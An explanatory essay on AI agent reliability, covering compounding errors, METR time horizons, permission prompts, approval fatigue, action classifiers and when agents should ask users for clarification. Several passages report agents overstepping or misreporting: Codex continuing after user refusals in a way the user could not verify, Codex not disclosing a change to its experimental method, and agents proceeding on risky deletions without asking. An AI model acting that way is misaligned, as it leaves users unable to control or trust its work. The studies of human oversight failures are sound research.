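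Longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones even when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The two groups were about equally accurate. This difference can't arise just because hard questions take longer and produce more random errors. But it doesn't prove that thinking longer causes random errors, since an attempt that goes wrong early may run longer because the model is trying to correct the mistake.

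When the researchers instead told models to reason for longer, accuracy rose, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger allowance gives a model more chances to go back and correct itself. A higher effort setting therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent more erratic.

Model size had mixed effects. Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the errors of larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path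 without straying.

Averaging several attempts can reduce random errors. With o4-mini, combining the answers from E attempts cut the variance to roughly 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged. This rarely works for actions, because an agent usually can't restore the original conditions between attempts.

The study covers only tasks with a known right answer, since researchers can't calculate bias without one. This leaves out most of what people ask of an assistant, such as planning a trip or replying tactfully to a landlord. Hägele and colleagues also believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they expect systematic errors to dominate as models improve. They are therefore extrapolating from short, well-defined tasks and 2025 models when they predict that advanced AI will tend to fail by accident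 rather than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

### How errors add up over a long task

One explanation for failures on long tasks is that small risks accumulate. If an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps without an error is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90% for ten steps, about 37% for 100, and below 1% for 500.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the agent never repairs an error and that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Neither assumption holds for real agents. Zhao and colleagues found that most successful attempts at command-line tasks included at least one error that the agent recovered from. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 80% of those errors, its rate of unrepaired errors is 0.2% per step, and it has an 82% chance of finishing 100 steps with none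 left (0.998¹⁰⁰).

Errors also cluster, because one wrong belief can cause errors at many later steps. Suppose an agent makes no errors in nine attempts out of ten, but starts the tenth from a false assumption and makes an error at 10% of its steps. Its average error rate is 1% per step, which doesn't show that all the errors occur in one attempt out of ten.

| How errors occur, at an average of 1% per step | Attempts of 100 steps with no unrepaired error |
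|---|---|
| Independent, never repaired | 37% |
| Independent, 80% repaired | 82% |
| Concentrated in one attempt out of ten, never repaired | 90% |

To predict how a long task will end, we would need to know the agent's error rate per step, how often it notices its mistakes, and how likely one mistake is to lead to another. Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long sessions among the open questions. Hägele and colleagues expect random deviations to build up unless something actively corrects them, and note that irreversible actions often prevent correction.

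Clustering also weakens the common precaution of having a second agent check the first. If two agents each miss 1% of errors independently, both will miss the same error only once in 10,000 cases. But models often learn from the same data and make the same mistakes. If the two agents always missed the same errors, the second would catch none that the first had missed.

### Capability and dependability

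Accuracy on both GAIA and τ-bench rose steadily across the 15 models. Rabanser and colleagues compared this with an overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as the steady and erratic agents do, and a user can plan around failures only with the steady one. The researchers accept that reliability would need no separate attention if an agent always succeeded, because it would automatically be consistent and could safely state 100% confidence. But they argue that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks, and that evaluators keep introducing harder ones.

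Their reply is convincing for today's agents, but greater capability does help. The erratic agent's consistency rose from 0.04 to 0.64 when its pass rate rose to 90%, and at 99% it would be 0.96. If Ruth only wants her bills paid, a capable enough agent may solve her problem. The gap persists mainly because people give better agents harder work and supervise them less. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be useful to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works alone.

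The evidence for slow progress also has limits. It comes from only one harness per benchmark, and another harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, might have produced a different pattern. A single task makes up almost 4% of the τ-bench set.

The best-known measure of agents' capability is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, defined it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

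METR's estimate of the horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was still rapid but was becoming harder to measure. A model with a 14.5-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and the figure alone doesn't show how much shorter a task must be before a user can count on success.

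If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time would be about 32% of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude Opus 4.6, that would be 4.7 hours, but METR's estimate was just over one hour. The model therefore failed more of the shorter tasks than it would have at a constant rate, so some short tasks were hard for it for reasons other than length.

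These estimates are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the same model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR has since added longer tasks. The estimates also depend on how analysts fit the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

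In records of agents at work, success depended on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Work that looked finished could still contain mistakes that needed substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

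In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He says benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, while real work is messier. METR's and OpenAI's figures are not exactly comparable, because METR gives models a fixed set of tasks while OpenAI estimates success from its own staff's projects. But METR's recent tests support Naam's point about grading. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. A long horizon on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a request that depends on judgment, even one a person could finish in ten minutes.

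Google DeepMind has begun to test whether models answer simple questions correctly every time, including when a question changes slightly. LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) dates the benchmark's launch to 24 November 2026. The benchmark contains 544 elementary questions covering 20 basic abilities. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on these questions over the previous six months. This suggests that consistency on simple questions may now be improving faster than results from the older models in Rabanser's study indicate, though the evidence comes from an AI company using its own benchmark. Google is running a public competition until 15 December to collect everyday questions that models still get wrong. The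 exam consists of single questions, so a good score would not show that an agent could complete a longer task with dozens of dependent steps without a mistake.

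## Do people catch mistakes when they are asked to approve each action?

A permission prompt asks the user to approve or refuse an action before the harness carries it out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most common and simplest safeguard for agents. Permission prompts often fail. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a dangerous command. In three other tests, where bad requests were far more common, people caught 45% to about 66% of them.

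### What a prompt expects of the user

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the user reads it, understands the action, knows enough about the circumstances to judge it, and refuses. Ruth read her payment request and understood it, but still approved payment to the wrong account because the screen didn't show the account number.

Approval prompts in coding agents often have the same weakness. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The project's files determine what "clean" deletes, so the user can't tell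 from the command alone whether it is safe.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approving each one. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example by showing a command that would run a script but not what the script would do. Some reports fell into both groups. Like other incident reports, these leave out the accidents that a prompt prevented.

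### How users respond to prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that, in actual use, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or told the harness to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

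As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had also created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that allowed, for example, anything run through Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A perfectly attentive user refuses those ten and approves the other 99%. Another user never considers the risks, but refuses 30 harmless requests because he has changed his mind about the task. He approves 97% and catches none of the harmful ones. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests were harmful and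 how many of those the user refused.

The contrast with plans is suggestive, but people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. They have less reason to care whether the agent lists a folder's contents.

The bypass figures are clearer evidence that prompts aren't working as intended, because people can't catch mistakes in prompts they never see. The 97% covers only actions that triggered a prompt. Some bypassing may be sensible, for instance when the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage.

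### Earlier warnings on phones and in browsers

Researchers were studying how people respond to security warnings long before AI agents existed. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined the list of permissions that Android phones showed before installing an app, using an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25 others. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that the permissions existed. However, the warnings helped a minority, as 20% of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

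A year later, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users in *Alice in Warningland*. Firefox users ignored fewer than one in ten warnings about malware or phishing. Chrome users ignored 70.2% of warnings that the browser could not confirm a website's identity. Whether people heed a warning therefore depends a great deal on what kind it is.

One likely reason for the difference is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal as it is repeated. The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, while many identity warnings appeared on harmless sites that were set up incorrectly. In Chrome, users dismissed the most common identity warning 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a rarer one about expired certificates. About half of those who dismissed the common warning did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the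 rarer one.

Akhawe and Felt caution that a person who ignores a warning may have made an informed decision. They found that extra steps did little to change people's minds. Firefox required three clicks to get past an identity warning, and 84% of users who made the first two also made the third.

Agents' permission prompts resemble the identity warnings more than the malware warnings. Nearly all the prompts are for acceptable actions, so users learn that approving is safe.

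### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

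Anthropic compared the testers with its action classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in the user's place. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

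The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, 89.6% of the commands that should have been stopped would have been caught, hardly more than the classifier caught alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but the evidence is not conclusive. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the command was random.

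Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the failures. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, when they had answered few prompts, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them reliable.

The exact figures are uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

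The participants' level of skill is also unclear. They are described as professional testers in the article but as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026). Willison accepts that people who must constantly confirm actions will not do it safely, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 study in which 57 people saw a security warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% ignored it, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In a later study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Developers protecting their own work might therefore catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

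Other features may have made the test too easy. People often take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them, and these commands were clearly dangerous, while a mistake like Ruth's would be harder to spot. The experiment is good evidence that people miss dangerous requests during repetitive work, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how many they miss when their own files or money are at risk.

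### Why other tests found higher rates

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were malicious. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, caught 45% of the malicious requests. Groups whose screens gave more information did better.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting out a calendar and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions were overeager. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overeager actions.

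A third test is a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) reports that the average player missed a third of the threats, based on about 40,000 plays. The game's creator notes that it is not an academic study. Players knew they were looking for threats, and the same person could play many times.

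| Who reviewed the requests | How common bad requests were | Share of bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers in a coding study | One per session | 13.6% |
| Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| People from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Players of a browser game | About 34% | About 66% |

The testers saw the fewest bad requests and did far worse than the other groups. This makes sense, because someone who has just refused a bad request has a reason to read the next one carefully. But the tests also differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the frequency of bad requests. For example, Yan described each action in plain language, while the game showed raw commands.

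Harmful requests are probably rarer in everyday use than in any of these tests. Someone who answers hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one is more like the paid testers than the game players, so the higher rates probably overstate how often people catch mistakes in routine work.

In the game, players also blocked safe commands. For example, they blocked a command that cleared old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. An agent will not save much time if its user blocks many safe commands.

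### Watching an agent work

Some agents let users watch each step and intervene. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this protects people from dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. The study used 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two participants each did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

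Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table of results shows that it helped in ten. In those ten, supervisors avoided the dark pattern more often than people working alone. They avoided it less often in two, and in the other four everyone avoided it, whether working alone or supervising. Only about 11 people supervised each task, so one person's decision could change a result by around nine percentage points.

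These figures compare supervising an agent with doing the task oneself, so they don't show how much a supervisor improves on an agent working alone. Operator's unsupervised results, from an earlier part of the study, give some indication. It avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided the pattern at least 90% of the time in the 11 tasks Operator had handled alone, and between 25% and 82% of the time in the other five. People who did those five tasks themselves also struggled, so a user may choose wrongly even when the agent is right to ask.

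Supervising the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and eight described switching between its written plan and its actions on the screen.

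Participants often avoided a dark pattern without recognising it. If the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, they stopped the task. This was a sensible precaution, but they were watching recordings and lost nothing by stopping. Someone who needs groceries delivered that evening might let the agent continue.

### How software practitioners decide

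Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

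The participants reported their own behaviour, and many may have overestimated how carefully they read. They were also volunteers, who may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

The interviews help explain why people stop reading. One practitioner said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast agent. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped after seeing many similar requests. A third often approved without much thought when rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants. A harness that learned from these approvals might give an agent more freedom because the user was tired.

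Reading and refusing a request may not be enough either. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. After a refusal, an agent should often look for another approach, but a user who objects to the goal itself needs a way to rule out every approach.

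### What makes a mistake easier to catch

People are most likely to catch a mistake when the approval request looks dangerous or out of place, and least likely when it looks routine, follows many harmless requests, or omits the facts that would reveal the mistake.

Practitioners already pay more attention to requests that look risky. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This helps with obvious dangers. Players of the browser game missed 11.7% of plainly destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the computer, but 35.0% of commands that reached beyond the task, such as one to read stored passwords.

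The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. The command sounds like a harmless check, but in this project it also sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed this. scalex.dev suggests that players didn't read the history closely, so having the relevant information somewhere on the screen isn't enough.

Users also tend to approve unrequested actions that seem helpful. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task didn't call for it. Only 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass, and seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. They seem to have judged actions more by whether they would mind them than by whether they had asked for them. A user who knowingly accepts an extra phone call has authorised it, so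 the 59.6% blocking rate may make these users look less careful than they were.

Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to remedy fatigue. A second group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. Yet this group blocked only about 40% of the overeager actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed every action individually. The participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overeager actions that went ahead.

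Yan didn't test why this happened. People may have assumed that the assistant was already following the rules they had set. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other participants, even though they had let more unrequested actions through.

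## When should an agent stop and ask, and what should it show?

A question from an agent costs the user time whether or not anything is wrong, and it prevents harm only if the user catches the error. An agent should therefore ask when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the chance that the user catches the error when asked, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the loss from interrupting the user.

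Suppose Ruth's assistant gets 2% of payments wrong, a wrong payment costs her $50, and she values the time it takes to answer a question about a payment at $0.50. If she catches every error, each question saves her an average of $1 (0.02 × $50), twice the value of her time. If she catches half, she breaks even. If she catches only 13.6%, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, a question saves her less than $0.14 and isn't worth asking.

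### How the stakes change the answer

The loss depends on the size of the payment and on whether Ruth can get the money back:

| Wrong payment | Loss | Value of asking if she catches every error | Value if she catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 bill, refundable with $5 worth of effort | $5 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| $50 bill, not refundable | $50 | $1.00 | $0.14 |
| $1,200 rent, not refundable | $1,200 | $24.00 | $3.26 |

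If each question costs $0.50, the assistant shouldn't ask Ruth about the refundable bill, however attentive she is, and it should ask about the rent even if she isn't very attentive. Whether it should ask about the nonrefundable $50 bill depends on how attentive she is.

A refund helps only if she notices the mistake. If she notices half of the wrong $50 payments in time, her average loss per wrong payment is $27.50, and a question is worth $0.55 to her if she is fully attentive. An agent therefore has reason to ask more often when an error would be hard to notice, even if it could be reversed.

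An assistant that could tell when it was likely to be wrong could also ask less often. Suppose its error rate is 11% on one payment in ten and 1% on the rest, so the average is still 2%. Asking about one of the doubtful $50 payments is worth about $0.75, even if Ruth catches only 13.6% of errors. Asking about any other $50 payment is worth at most $0.50, so it never brings a gain.

The rule treats q as fixed. If people read less carefully as prompts accumulate, each question makes the later ones less useful, so it costs more than $0.50. The rule also ignores the harm done when a user refuses a correct action.

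The most serious gap concerns rare catastrophes. Suppose an action could cost Ruth $200,000, and the chance of that is somewhere between one in a million and one in 10,000. The expected loss is then between $0.20 and $20, so the rule could support either asking or proceeding. Ruth can't determine the probability from experience, because she could use the assistant for years without seeing such an error. Requiring confirmation every time, or forbidding such actions, makes more sense than relying on an estimate of p.

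### When to check during a long task

The rule applies to one action at a time, but an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones, so the timing of a check matters too. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began *When Should Users Check?* with an exploratory study in which eight people gave commercial agents five tasks, such as planning a trip, filling a shopping cart and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking the work only at the end.

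Participants usually followed the same routine, which the researchers call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. They compared the final screen with what they had wanted. If it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from that point. In five of the 40 attempts, they missed an error. Some of these errors were debatable, such as a hotel that cost slightly more but was easier to reach.

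Zhou and colleagues then built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time. For each possible position of the next check, the model adds the time to confirm the result to the expected time to find any mistakes and redo the work, weighting each possible position of the first error by its probability. It works backwards from the last step to find the best schedule.

Their shopping task, which has eight steps of 20 seconds each, shows the trade-off. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, taking 140 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, it redoes only three, taking 60 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 7, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the extra check only shortens the search for the mistake.

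The model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that users search for errors from the last confirmed step onwards, and that one error spoils every later step until someone corrects it. Once the user confirms a step, all earlier steps count as correct. It also assumes that a user who checks always recognises an error, which amounts to setting q to 1. The model counts only time, so a wrong $5 purchase is as bad as a wrong $5,000 purchase if both take equally long to redo.

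In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from early errors, where the time fell by about 29%. It fell by about 2% for errors in the middle and rose by 4.5% for late ones.

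Every attempt in this comparison contained an error. When an agent usually succeeds, most intermediate checks find nothing, so they would save less time and might make the task take longer. The agent's work also made up 78% of the measured time, and participants waited while it ran. Someone who would rather do other things while the agent works might prefer a single check at the end, even if the task takes longer overall.

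### Clarifying the request

If early errors do the most harm, the best time to ask may be before the work starts. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before it began programming.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
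|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions first, with 67% of its projects passing every test. Asking questions helped a great deal but did not recover everything the request had left out. Agents also misunderstood some of the answers. Depending on the model, they later misdescribed 3% to 6% of the requirements the client had fully explained.

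The researchers had instructed these agents to clarify critical details, so the results show how much good answers help, but not whether agents ask without being told to. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide whether to ask. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated person questions.

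The four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had full information, but 5% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The researchers designed the tasks so that an agent could not pass by guessing, which makes the drop steeper than it would be on most everyday requests.

Many of the gaps became apparent only after the agent started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. Asking questions only at the start is therefore not enough for tasks like these.

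Agents can also ask too many questions. Trinh and colleagues score agents on both the share of gaps they resolve and the share of their questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%, because 8% of its questions are relevant. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. How often an agent asks is also a poor measure of its judgment. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to weigh the value of a question, found that methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how well they recognised when a question was needed.

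### Which gaps agents overlook

Agents are more likely to ask about missing or unclear information when it stops them than when it makes their action dangerous. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, removing or blurring the goal, the context or the constraints. Without a stated goal, agents completed 14% of tasks, compared with 77% with full information. Without the constraints, they still completed 77.5%, but every completed run broke one of the missing rules.

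To estimate how much asking could help, the researchers took each run in which an agent had asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average on the full version of the task. Estimated success rose by 24 percentage points when goals were missing, but by only three when constraints were missing. The gain for constraints was small because agents rarely asked about them. Answers could still help, since agents given full information succeeded in 76.5% of runs. An agent has little reason to ask about a constraint it hasn't been told about, so users can help by stating constraints in the request.

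Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found a similar pattern in 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each request, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target and how much damage a mistake could do. Agents responded to p in the asking rule, asking more often when the target was unclear. But they hardly responded to L, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread to shared or live systems.

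Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent something specific to ask about, because it can see the possible targets, while greater danger doesn't point to any missing fact. Naming the target made the largest difference to the outcome. Of the runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were successful and safe when the request identified the exact target, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. The models were small or are now dated, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer ones may ask more sensibly.

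How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. The same model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, another harness. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it.

An answer can also come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at set points during a task. On short tasks of six to 20 actions, agents that learned the true goal 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks. This fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through. At 70% of the way through, it was 39%, about the same as if they never learned it. Information about which data to use remained somewhat helpful until about halfway.

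The decline was much less steep in code repair, where agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. On a third set of tasks, agents succeeded too rarely for timing to make a reliable difference. The results support asking about the goal early, but they don't establish one deadline for every kind of work.

### What other kinds of question can catch

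Clarifying a request can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes later while carrying it out. Other forms of question catch different errors:

| Form | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the request | Misread goals, unstated limits, unclear targets | Mistakes in carrying out a clear request |
| Approving a plan | A wrong approach, unwanted steps | Wrong details, later departures from the plan |
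| Confirming one action | A wrong target, amount or recipient; an overeager action | Errors that depend on earlier steps the prompt doesn't show |
| Choosing among valid options | A wrong guess about what the user prefers | Errors that all the options share |
| Pausing or taking over | Visible errors while work is under way | Fast actions, and errors that nobody is watching for |

A plan lets the user correct the agent before it changes anything. If the assistant's plan for Ruth's bill included a transfer from her savings, she could remove that step. But a plan to "pay Northfield Energy" would look right whichever account the assistant later chose.

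An agent should ask again when it departs from an approved plan in a way that could affect the result. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that switched to a backup method after a failure, which changed how its experiment was randomised. OpenAI's Codex did not mention the change until the researchers added software that reviews such decisions.

Offering a choice between options works well when nothing is strictly wrong. In another example, the user had asked for a model that did well on two measures without saying which mattered more. The review software prompted a question, and the user chose one measure. A yes-or-no question would have hidden the alternative.

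To offer such a choice, the agent has to recognise that it is making a decision the user would care about. Sun, Yan and their co-authors tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The models had to identify the decision using only the record before the objection. The best average score was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with software that organised the evidence for the models.

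Pausing an agent or taking over from it depends on the user noticing the error unprompted. In the exploratory study by Zhou and colleagues, six of the eight participants said that even though they could take over, they were still unsure when to look. Even a user who is watching may be too slow. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, took nine seconds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists "no timely intervention" as a type of failure in which the user can see the problem but has no real chance to stop it.

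### What a prompt should show

When an agent asks permission for a single action, what the request shows affects how many errors people catch. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the full invoice records into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it. The auditor is the right recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't see the mistake from the permission request.

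They compared four screens, with 20 people using each:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
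| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen would show that the attachment came from the full invoice records and that approval would send it to the auditor. It would not label this a violation, so the user would still have to compare it with the original instruction. The advantage over the log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The unsafe requests also came from planted instructions, so the results may differ for an agent's ordinary mistakes.

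The fuller screen took about twice as long to read as the short description (33.2 seconds rather than 16.3), so it isn't worth using for everything. If 16.3 seconds of the user's time costs $0.50, reading the fuller screen costs about $1.02. The fuller screen raises the share of unsafe requests caught from 45% to about 76%. At an error rate of 2%, that is worth the extra time only if a mistake would cost more than about $84. An agent can therefore use a short prompt, or none, when a mistake would be cheap, and save the fuller screen for actions where a mistake would be expensive.

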